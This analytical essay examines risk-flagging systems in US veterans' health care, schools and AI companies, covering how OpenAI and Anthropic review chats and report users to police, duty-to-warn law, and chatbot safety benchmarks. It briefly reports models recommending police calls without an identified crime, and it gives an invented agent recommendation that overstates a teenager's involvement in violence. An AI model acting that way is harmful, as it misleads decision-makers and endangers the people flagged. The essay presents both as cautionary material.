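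It is less clear how much of the fall was due to the reviews. The trial measured the effect of labelling more patients "very high risk" and requiring reviews for them, but most of these patients never got one. If the reviews alone produced the 22% fall, they must have prevented about four in five deaths among the extra patients reviewed, assuming those patients were at average risk, which is hard to believe. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have had to prevent only about one in five, which is more plausible. The label itself may also have led doctors to see patients more often or change their prescriptions.

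The researchers added deaths to the outcomes after the trial had begun, and they treat the result as exploratory. In its favour, death records are nearly complete, whereas hospital staff may never learn of an overdose that a patient survives at home. Closer attention to patients could also have uncovered more overdoses and falls, which would hide a real improvement. The trial cannot show whether the score helps without the reviews, because staff could already see the scores before the change. It also does not cover the top 1%, whom every centre had to review throughout.

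### Patients whom the reviews may have harmed

A later analysis of the same trial covered only high-risk patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). Mandatory review raised their odds of death, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023). The odds were higher still among patients whose doctors stopped their opioids after the review.

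Rastegar, a doctor who commented on the analysis, suggests that clinicians may have cut the drugs too quickly or lacked the resources to support patients with a new diagnosis. Clinicians did not choose at random whose opioids to stop, so the patients who lost them may already have been in more danger. A result for one subgroup is also more likely to be due to chance than a result for the whole trial. Rastegar's explanation is still plausible, because a patient who suddenly loses a prescription may turn to street drugs of unknown strength.

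If the finding is right, the review protected most patients but endangered some of those who most needed help. Hospitals could keep the reviews and start addiction treatment before anyone reduces a patient's opioids.

### A flag for suicide risk

The veterans' health system also uses a model to find patients at risk of suicide. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has scored patients every month and flagged the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support. The clinician and patient might write a safety plan that lists warning signs and people to call in a crisis.

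McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that by December 2018, clinicians were trying to reach 86% of flagged patients and succeeding with 71% of those they tried. The evaluation covered 173,313 people. Patients often get flagged during a crisis and then improve without extra help, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's benefit. The researchers therefore applied the model to records from before the programme to find similar patients who received no outreach. They also adjusted for changes among patients just below the threshold.

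The programme was associated with more completed appointments, more new safety plans, and fewer emergency visits and psychiatric admissions. The chance of a documented suicide attempt in the next six months fell by 2 percentage points, or by 5 after adjustment for age and sex. The gap between these estimates is large for such a simple adjustment, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and found no clear effect on deaths from suicide or from all causes. But suicide is rare even among these patients. The researchers estimated they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, and they had fewer than 270,000.

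*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide had not been flagged, and that about one in 2,000 flagged patients died by suicide. Almost every flag is therefore a false positive, which is tolerable when a flag leads to a phone call but would be indefensible if it led to detention in a psychiatric ward.

In 2024, journalists at The Fuller Project revealed that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to being a divorced or widowed woman. It also left out violence by a partner and sexual trauma during military service. One in three women veterans report such trauma to their doctors. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) says that the charity Disabled American Veterans had raised similar concerns that March.

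The department launched a new version in 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). It counts both kinds of violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. ORNL's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says the developers used 650 inputs and data on more than 7 million veterans, and that the new version finds more cases and performs equitably across groups. All the published evaluations of attempts and deaths cover the old version.

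### A flag for violence

Hospitals also flag patients who may be violent. Staff usually add these behavioural flags to a patient's record themselves, often after an incident, and colleagues see them at later visits. The flags have a reasonable purpose, since a nurse who knows that a patient has hit someone can bring a colleague or keep the door open.

In *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) examined 426,858 emergency department visits by 195,691 patients. Of these patients, 683 had a behavioral flag in their records. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 white patients. The gap alone does not prove bias, because it does not show how the patients behaved.

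*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* comes closer to showing bias. Staff at one children's emergency department recorded answers to questions about aggression. Black youths received a high-risk flag more often than white youths even when the recorded answers were similar. Staff may have seen behaviour that the questions did not capture, and the results may differ at other hospitals.

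In *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 55,865 hospital encounters and found higher rates of behavioral flags for Black children, particularly those under eight. A four-year-old poses little physical threat to a nurse, and Edwell and colleagues suggest that staff may be reacting to the families. If so, a child could have a warning on their record because a parent raised their voice.

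It is harder to tell how a flag changes care. Flagged patients might wait longer or get fewer tests because staff avoid them, or because the patients are more agitated or leave early. A hospital could learn more by removing old flags from a random selection of patients with no recent incidents, then comparing waiting times, tests and assaults on staff between them and similar patients who kept their flags. Removing flags would carry risks, so the hospital would have to exclude patients with a history of serious violence.

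### Patients with both flags

The veterans' health system puts warnings on patients' records for suicide risk and for violent behaviour, and one patient can have both. None of these studies followed patients with both warnings, so any account of what happens to them is partly inference.

Imagine a veteran whom REACH VET has flagged for suicide risk. His clinician phones him and tells him to come to the emergency department if he feels worse. When he arrives, the nurse sees a warning in his record about an assault two years ago and calls a security guard, who stands near him while he waits. The guard may keep the staff safe, but the veteran may feel like a suspect and leave before anyone assesses him. If the two warnings are in different parts of the record, the clinician may not have known that a guard would be called, and the guard may not know that the veteran is at risk of suicide.

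The closest evidence concerns veterans who have been in trouble with the law. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that veterans in contact with the department's justice programmes die by suicide at a rate of about 150 per 100,000 a year, compared with about 40 for the department's other patients. The original model missed 82.4% of suicides among veterans with legal involvement, and a larger share of suicides overall. An arrest is not the same as a behavioural flag, but the figures suggest that staff should not worry less about suicide because a patient has a history of trouble.

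A hospital could write one plan for a patient with both flags. Under that plan, staff might assign a nurse he trusts, offer him a quiet room, and have security stay out of sight unless called. This would require whoever places the second flag to check whether the patient already has the first.

### Who gets blamed

The four flags reach different people, who have different options and fear different mistakes.

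| Flag | Who receives it | What they can do | What they are most likely to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarxCare | One prescriber or pharmacist | Supply, reduce or refuse the drug, or refer the patient | An overdose on a drug they supplied |
| STORM | A team of clinicians | Review the case, add safeguards or change the treatment | A review that nobody completed |
| REACH VET | A coordinator and the patient's clinician | Call the patient and offer more care | A patient whom nobody tried to reach |
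| Behavioural flag | Whoever treats the patient next | Take precautions, call security or keep a distance | An injury to a colleague |

A pharmacist who sees a high NarxCare score during a busy shift cannot assemble a team or provide addiction treatment, but can refuse the prescription in a minute. STORM's users have more options and must also account for inaction. When the department ordered the reviews in 2018, it warned half of its medical centres, chosen at random, that they would face extra support and oversight if they completed too few (*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*).

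Fear of blame can make refusing to prescribe attractive even when it is worse for patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have high scores, and that 10 would die of an overdose if their doctors kept prescribing. If the doctors stopped, 12 would die from street drugs or suicide. Two more patients would die if the doctors stopped, but doctors who kept prescribing would be easier to blame because their names would be on the pills that killed their patients.

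Oliva points out that law enforcement agencies designed and paid for the monitoring platforms and search the data for prescribers to investigate. A doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score therefore leaves a record that an investigator could later use. In NASCSA's *Jennifer D. Oliva, JD., Discusses flaws in prescription drugs surveillance (PDMP)*, Oliva questions whether doctors' reliance on the scores is truly voluntary. London, a physician, makes a similar complaint in *Predicting Drug Diversion*, writing that doctors now have to act as law enforcement, against their training.

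These are arguments from law and experience, and nobody has measured how many refusals come from fear of liability. A doctor may also refuse to prescribe opioids because they are dangerous for the patient, because a pharmacy or insurer has set a limit, or because of prejudice against people with addiction. The blanket limits that followed the 2016 guidelines show that doctors can cut back on prescribing without looking at anyone's score.

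Researchers could use a change in the law to test the explanation. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that to convict a doctor of unlawful prescribing, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. If fear of prosecution causes many refusals, refusals of patients with high scores should have fallen after the ruling relative to refusals of patients with low scores. But doctors can still lose their licence or face a lawsuit, so a small change would not rule out fear of liability in general.

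Liability may also help explain why STORM seems to have worked better than NarxCare. Patients who sue over negligent care at a veterans' hospital generally sue the federal government rather than the doctor, and a team shares responsibility for each decision. A private hospital that copied STORM's software without its teams or legal protection might see more refusals.

Another approach is to also make it risky for doctors to refuse care without justification. Pendo and Oliva (2025) argue that patients who lose care because of these scores could sue under disability discrimination law, including the Americans with Disabilities Act. They also want to strengthen a 2024 federal rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms. Such lawsuits would give doctors a reason to examine patients before acting on their scores. But the lawsuits could also make cautious doctors afraid both to prescribe and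 to refuse, and these doctors might then avoid taking on patients with chronic pain. To prevent that, the law would also have to protect doctors who keep treating high-scoring patients, provided they record their reasons and take sensible precautions, such as prescribing naloxone.

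## Software that reads messages and decides whom to tell

Schools and AI companies use software that reads what people write, often within minutes, and flags signs that they may hurt themselves or someone else. Somebody then has to decide whether to tell a parent, a counsellor, the police or nobody.

### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, covers what happens after an alert.

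In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. One asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. The school's software picked up the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

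Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the product was meant to spot early signs of trouble before anyone needs the police, and that the school had not used it that way. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, so staff had to report the message if they read it as such a threat. With the software, that rule also applied to private jokes that no teacher would otherwise have seen.

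Alerts can also lead to forced psychiatric examinations. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those children may have been close to suicide. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that very many children who go through such an examination remember it as traumatic. Because the examination takes away the child's liberty, it is in effect a punishment even when it is meant to protect.

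The companies do not publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from a district that kept its own. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. The software also wrongly flagged a photography class for nudity, and it flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted its settings. Officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member defended it as a trade-off for the greater good.

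Both sides may be right about Lawrence, because two false alarms for every real concern do far less harm when a counsellor follows them up than when the police do.

Lightspeed told Teen Vogue that federal law requires schools to monitor their devices and that trained staff help to reduce false alerts. But human review does not protect the records that alerts create. In an investigation carried by Newsday, reporters who asked for records about school monitoring accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could have read.

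### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has no teacher or counsellor who knows the user. It explained what it does instead in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on.
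3. For a small number of cases, the company investigates further and assesses the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases end at the second step, which involves only the company and the user. A user can appeal a ban, but an appeal is much less useful after OpenAI has reported the user, because the police will already have read the messages.

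### Two routes, one for suicide and one for violence

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. But it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT would instead direct suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.

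There are good reasons for the split. Someone threatened by a user cannot take precautions unless she is told, whereas a suicidal user already knows about the danger. People may also be less willing to mention suicidal thoughts if they expect the police to come to their home. But under the policy, a user may announce a suicide attempt and nobody will come. When a veterans' hospital's suicide model flags a patient, the hospital can ask a clinician to phone them, but OpenAI has no equivalent.

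OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, added in May 2026, that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a contact. The nominee has a week to accept. If the software later detects serious signs of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes nothing the user wrote.

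This is a supportive response, because users choose it and can cancel it at any time. But it helps only people who set it up in advance and have somebody to name, which may exclude the loneliest users.

OpenAI's policy on notifying the police became firmer over the same period. In August 2025, the company said it "may" refer imminent threats to them. By April 2026, it said that it does notify them when the risk is imminent and credible, and that its criteria were flexible enough to cover a user who never states a target, a method and a time. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes further measures the company announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who fixates on violence, and the company may suspend the account if this keeps happening.

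The announced policy now looks like this:

| | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Signs of violence towards others |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in the chat | A supportive reply and details of a crisis line | ChatGPT refuses to help with planning and may end the chat |
| Whom OpenAI may tell about an adult | The trusted contact, if there is one | The police |
| Whom OpenAI may tell about a teenager with a linked parent account | The parent | The police, and the parent if OpenAI closes the account |

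OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of this information.

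Without knowing what police found, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. If most of the 200 people were joking, OpenAI is sending police to the wrong homes. If nearly all were planning an attack, the threshold is probably too high and the company is likely missing others. A useful report would give the number of conversations that reached each of the four steps and what police found when they followed up the referrals.

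### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant, five pupils aged 11 to 13 and herself.

OpenAI had flagged her account about eight months earlier, in June 2025, over conversations about gun violence. The province of British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and the company's leaders did not do so. OpenAI deactivated the account, but she allegedly kept using ChatGPT through another. The province relies partly on whistleblowers and on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, and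 its allegations have not gone to trial. More than 30 survivors and victims' families have brought their own cases.

OpenAI has said the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. According to the province, Altman later apologised for not contacting them.

Closing the account penalized her without protecting anyone. If the province is right about the second account, the ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT, and it gave no one who knew her a reason to step in. In June 2025, OpenAI was essentially choosing between banning her and reporting her to the police, with no intermediate option such as calling a local mental health team.

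It is harder to say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have found grounds to remove any guns from the home, or they might have spoken to her once and left. It is also unclear whether the April 2026 rules would have changed the decision. They no longer require a user to name a date, but they still require an imminent risk, and an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense.

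### Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, started writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account based on USA Today and court records, reports that his messages quickly moved from the break-up to threats of rape, murder and suicide. In one message, he planned to wait for his former girlfriend with flowers in the car park of her gym, and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back.

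OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May. Deputies checked on the woman, who was 21. She had broken up with him by phone because she feared his reaction in person, and he had kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps. She had saved screenshots of many of the messages he sent her. Deputies compared them with the chat logs and arrested him about six days after the logs arrived.

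Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He had faced up to 25 years in prison. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested After OpenAI* reports that he was sentenced to eight years' probation with two years of electronic monitoring. The plea agreement left him without a felony conviction. He also has to stay away from the woman, own no guns and complete a psychological course, which is coercive help because refusing it could send him to prison.

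Both of OpenAI's routes applied to Zhou. If he had planned only his own death, the policy would have kept his case from the police. Because he also planned to kill someone else, the police route took precedence, which is hard to fault when a young woman's life may have been at stake. But he had also described his own suicide, and he had now lost his job and faced years in prison. Whoever receives such a report needs to treat him as someone who may harm himself as well as others, for example by having a clinician see him in custody.

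The woman's screenshots made the evidence stronger than the chat logs alone. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said Zhou owned no guns. Without the screenshots, deputies would have had to guess which of Zhou's statements to believe.

They also saw only Zhou's messages, because the logs left out ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read them thought Zhou was rehearsing and planning rather than vaguely venting. The deputy may well be right, but a detailed plan looks different if the user volunteered it than if the chatbot kept asking what would happen next. The same complaint has come up in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. According to Rijo, OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities.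 The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators got his messages but not the chatbot's replies.

### A "diary" in Florida

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

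Zhou had been harassing a real person for weeks, and his messages to ChatGPT helped show how dangerous he was. The Florida woman's alleged crime, by contrast, is the message itself, and she apparently did not know that anyone at Anthropic could read it.

Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Prosecutors could argue that a company's reviewers count as other people. If a court agreed, the human review meant to protect users from the software's mistakes would also help make a private outburst an offence. Anthropic was not necessarily wrong to make the call, since a company that reads a specific plan to attack a police building cannot easily tell a diary entry from a warning. But officers could have visited her, judged how serious she was and arranged for her to see a clinician, without charging her with a felony.

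### The duty to warn

Therapists had to decide whom to tell about a threat long before AI companies did. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

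Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who believes, or should believe, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. Many American states have since adopted some version of the duty, often limited to serious threats against an identifiable person.

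It is uncertain whether the duty extends to AI companies. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from one another. The court in *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI does not treat its users, has no licence to do so, and does not know most of them by sight. But many users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and the company's trained reviewers assess how dangerous some of them are. Once a reviewer has read a plan to kill a named woman, the company knows roughly what Poddar's psychologist knew.

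A lawsuit by a woman known as Jane Doe could test the point. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity involving weapons of mass casualty. She says a safety team reviewed and restored the account the next day, although the chats named people he was targeting. She then reported him, and OpenAI called her report extremely serious but took no further action. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, this case is closer to *Tarasoff* than Tumbler Ridge is, because the chats named people OpenAI could have warned.

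If a duty depends on what a company's reviewers have read, the company could avoid it by reading less. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every large chatbot company to look for threats, but the law would then require monitoring of everyone who uses those companies' chatbots.

The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, lets companies give users' messages to the government in an emergency that involves a risk of death or serious injury. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Zhou case, points out that the Act does not specify safety standards, so each company sets its own. The emergency exception covers disclosure to government bodies and does not mention the person under threat, so it encourages companies to tell the police, as the psychologist did in 1969, rather than the potential victim.

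Lawmakers have so far been more specific about suicide than about violence. A 2025 California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It does not require them to report anyone to the police. Pressure on companies to act on threats to others comes mainly from the courts and prosecutors. British Columbia wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Quartz (2026) reports that Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April over a university shooting and demanded its internal policies on users who threaten others.

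### Should companies report more people?

The case for reporting more is that the company may be the only one who knows about a planned attack. A teenager may describe her plan in detail to a chatbot and say nothing to her parents or teachers. Failing to stop her would also do enormous harm. If preventing a school shooting is worth 1,000 times the harm of an unneeded police visit, and a visit would prevent it, then sending an officer is justified when the probability of an attack is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

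If each person reported had a 0.1% risk of committing a shooting, police would make 999 unneeded visits for each shooter they stopped, and some of those visits would go badly. Many of those 999 people would be in distress, since anger and despair often come out in the same conversation. Police would soon stop taking the reports seriously. A higher threshold would avoid this but miss some attackers.

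The other fear is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. 虎嗅网's article warns that users who worry about surveillance will censor themselves, and those who need help will stay hidden. Zhou's first messages were about a break-up. A man in his position who has read about the arrest may write nothing. Then nobody will suggest a crisis line to him, and no reviewer will see any later threats. He could also switch to a model on his own computer, where no company can read his messages.

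Some evidence from therapy suggests that more reporting does not always mean less violence. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have said less to their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is not conclusive, since states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, and it may not apply to chatbot users, who are not patients.

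OpenAI could measure whether news of Zhou's case made its users keep quiet. The Palm Beach Post covered the case, so people in that part of Florida were more likely than most to hear about it. If the share of conversations that mention suicide or violence fell there afterwards, but not in similar places, people were probably keeping quiet, because a newspaper story is unlikely to have made them less distressed. If nothing changed, there would be less reason to worry that users will keep quiet, at least when cases like his are occasional.

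Clearer notice would be fairer to people such as the woman in Bonita Springs, who could then decide what to write. It would probably also make some of them write less. Companies cannot fully avoid this trade-off, but they can reduce it by rarely reporting users to the police and by telling them that suicidal thoughts alone will not lead to a report.

### How well do models judge danger?

Humans make the final decision in all of these cases, but software chooses what they see, and the chatbot replies long before any reviewer does. In an early test of such judgement, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave three leading models, now long out of date, videos from home security cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models often recommended calling the police even when they had not identified a crime, and some did so less often in mostly white neighbourhoods.

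*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 newer models on 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug misuse, along with some that involved no risk. The best scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, and the worst scored 52. Nearly all sounded supportive, but the weaker ones failed mostly because they did not ask enough questions to find out how much danger the person was in.

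Flagging a message as risky is not enough to make a weak model respond safely. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Some refused to engage, which can harm a person who is asking for support rather than instructions. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them more willing to engage, but it did not reliably make their replies safer. Giving them a protocol written by clinicians did both.

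*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety layer that can be added to any chatbot. A small classifier reads each message together with the earlier ones and labels it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A second model then checks whether a flagged message shows real danger or is, for example, a figure of speech. If it confirms the danger, the layer gives the chatbot clinical guidance for its reply.

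The team simulated conversations based on real online accounts of distress and let each one continue both with and without the layer. Five psychologists judged the replies. The table shows the estimated chance of a proper escalation, meaning a proportionate reply that asks about the danger and offers suitable crisis resources:

| Chatbot | Without the safety layer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |
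| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |

The weaker model gained most, and the layer did not clearly make either model overreact. The gains were large, but the margins of error are wide and most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. "Escalation" here meant saying something in the chat, not calling anyone, so the results do not show that software can decide when to involve the police.

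Threats to others were also harder to classify than self-harm. Areias and colleagues counted a flag as correct if at least one psychologist saw a danger, and by that standard 84% of the flags for harm to others were correct. When they required a majority to agree, the figure fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed.

Even the higher figure would not hold among ordinary users, because about a third of the test conversations involved harm to others. The layer correctly flagged 92% of those and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. In a million conversations with 100 real threats, those rates would produce 92 correct flags and about 70,000 false ones. The layer would flag everyday requests for recipes or homework help less often than it flagged the simulated conversations, but reviewers would still have to discard most of the flagged conversations.

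Models also need to detect danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety concerns from one chat to the next for a limited time. In the company's own tests of long conversations, its updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistake in one chat could still affect how ChatGPT treats the user in the next.

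Better models may not remove the hardest part of the decision, which is judging how severe a risk is. In K-Bench, the clinicians agreed with one another 98% of the time on whether a chatbot had shown sound clinical judgement, but only 75% of the time on the severity of the risk, and 66% for suicide. They disagreed most often about whether a risk was high or imminent. OpenAI's rule for calling the police depends on the same distinction. The psychologists in the safety layer study found it even harder to agree on threats to others.

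## How an AI system should recommend action on an ambiguous flag

Even clinicians disagree about how dangerous someone is, so an AI system that recommends actions should show staff which of its statements are established facts, which are inferences and which are recommendations.

In this invented case, a city's violence prevention office uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look up records, draft recommendations and send messages. The agent receives a flag for Theo, who is 17. His score for being "involved in violence" is 91 out of 100. Three weeks ago, someone shot him in the leg. Police have arrested him twice, once for a fight at school and once for riding in a stolen car.

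A poor recommendation might read:

> Theo is at very high risk of violence (91/100). His gunshot injury and two arrests confirm that he is involved in an active conflict. I recommend an urgent home visit by the police gang unit, with youth services present.

A busy manager could easily approve this, because it is short and mentions youth services. But nothing in the file shows that Theo is in a conflict, and he may have been walking past one.

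A better recommendation would take a minute longer to read:

- **Risk to Theo:** about a 12% chance of being shot in the next 18 months, from a model trained only on gunshot victims.
- **Risk to others:** no reliable estimate. The file has no report that he has carried a gun or threatened anyone.
- **Action:** ask the outreach worker who met him in hospital to visit this week and offer counselling and a safe place to stay. He can refuse, and the offer stays open.
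- **Evidence:** promising for similar programmes, but weak for teenagers who have already been shot.
- **Not available:** a job. The city's main programme takes only adults, and the summer scheme starts in June.
- **Not known:** whether he fears another attack or is planning to retaliate. The outreach worker should ask.
- **Police:** no grounds for a visit now. Call them at once if someone reports a gun and a target.
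- **Decision:** Ana Ruiz, programme manager, by noon tomorrow.
- **Notice:** the outreach worker tells Theo what the office holds about him and how to correct it.

### Report the two risks separately

Ruiz cannot tell from the score of 91 whether Theo is more likely to be shot or to shoot someone. The better recommendation includes no figure for the risk to others, because police catch too few shooters for a reliable estimate. If the city had only the combined score, the agent should say so and not invent two numbers from it.

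Courts already separate some risks. According to Imai and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives American judges one score for missing a court date, another for any new crime and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. But all three concern what the defendant may do, not whether he is in danger himself.

With separate figures, the office can give the victim score to outreach workers and keep it from the police. But this can leave a victim unwarned. Detectives may have heard that someone is looking for Theo, while only the outreach worker knows where he is sleeping. The office should therefore withhold the score but make sure the police and outreach workers tell each other about specific threats. A detective can pass on a warning for Theo without seeing his score, and the worker can call the police if Theo names someone he intends to shoot. Some warnings still won't be passed on,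 because detectives who don't know Theo is at risk may not think to call.

### Name the action and the evidence that it works

A recommendation should name the action, what it is supposed to change and how good the evidence is that it works. "Refer to youth services" is too vague, because it could mean anything from a leaflet to a year of counselling.

For a teenager like Theo, some of the best evidence concerns summer jobs. In a randomised trial published in 2014, the economist Sara Heller found that an eight-week job reduced violent-crime arrests among pupils at 13 Chicago high schools by 43% over 16 months. Most of those pupils had no arrest record, and the trial did not show that a job prevents a second gunshot wound. The agent should mention both limits if it recommends a summer job.

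Prediction alone may achieve little. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students' success. They also cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the students and study methods differed, but the university tested a form of help and not just a warning.

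Applied strictly, this rule would leave the agent with almost nothing to recommend, since few services for wounded teenagers are supported by strong trials. But the standard of evidence can depend on the action. If Theo can refuse counselling, weak evidence is enough to offer it, because a useless offer would take an hour or two of his time. A curfew needs much better evidence, because he would lose his evenings whether or not it worked.

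### Require evidence beyond the score before any sanction

Theo's score was calculated from his injury and arrests, so they can't confirm it. The poor recommendation counts the same facts twice by citing them as confirmation.

Suppose that 5% of people with records like Theo's will shoot someone, which is odds of 5 to 95. New evidence multiplies those odds by how much more common it is among future shooters than among everyone else. If a credible report of a gun and a named target is 40 times as common among future shooters, the new odds are

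(5/95) × 40 ≈ 2.1

or a probability of about 68%. Repeating the injury and the arrests multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 5%.

A probability of 68% would justify an urgent investigation and a warning to the target, but not punishing Theo for a shooting that has not happened. If he is carrying a gun illegally, police can arrest him for that, with the same evidence they would need to arrest anyone else.

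The evidence also has to be real. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model could add content to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong enough to charge someone. The agent should link each fact to the original record, and whoever approves a sanction should open that record.

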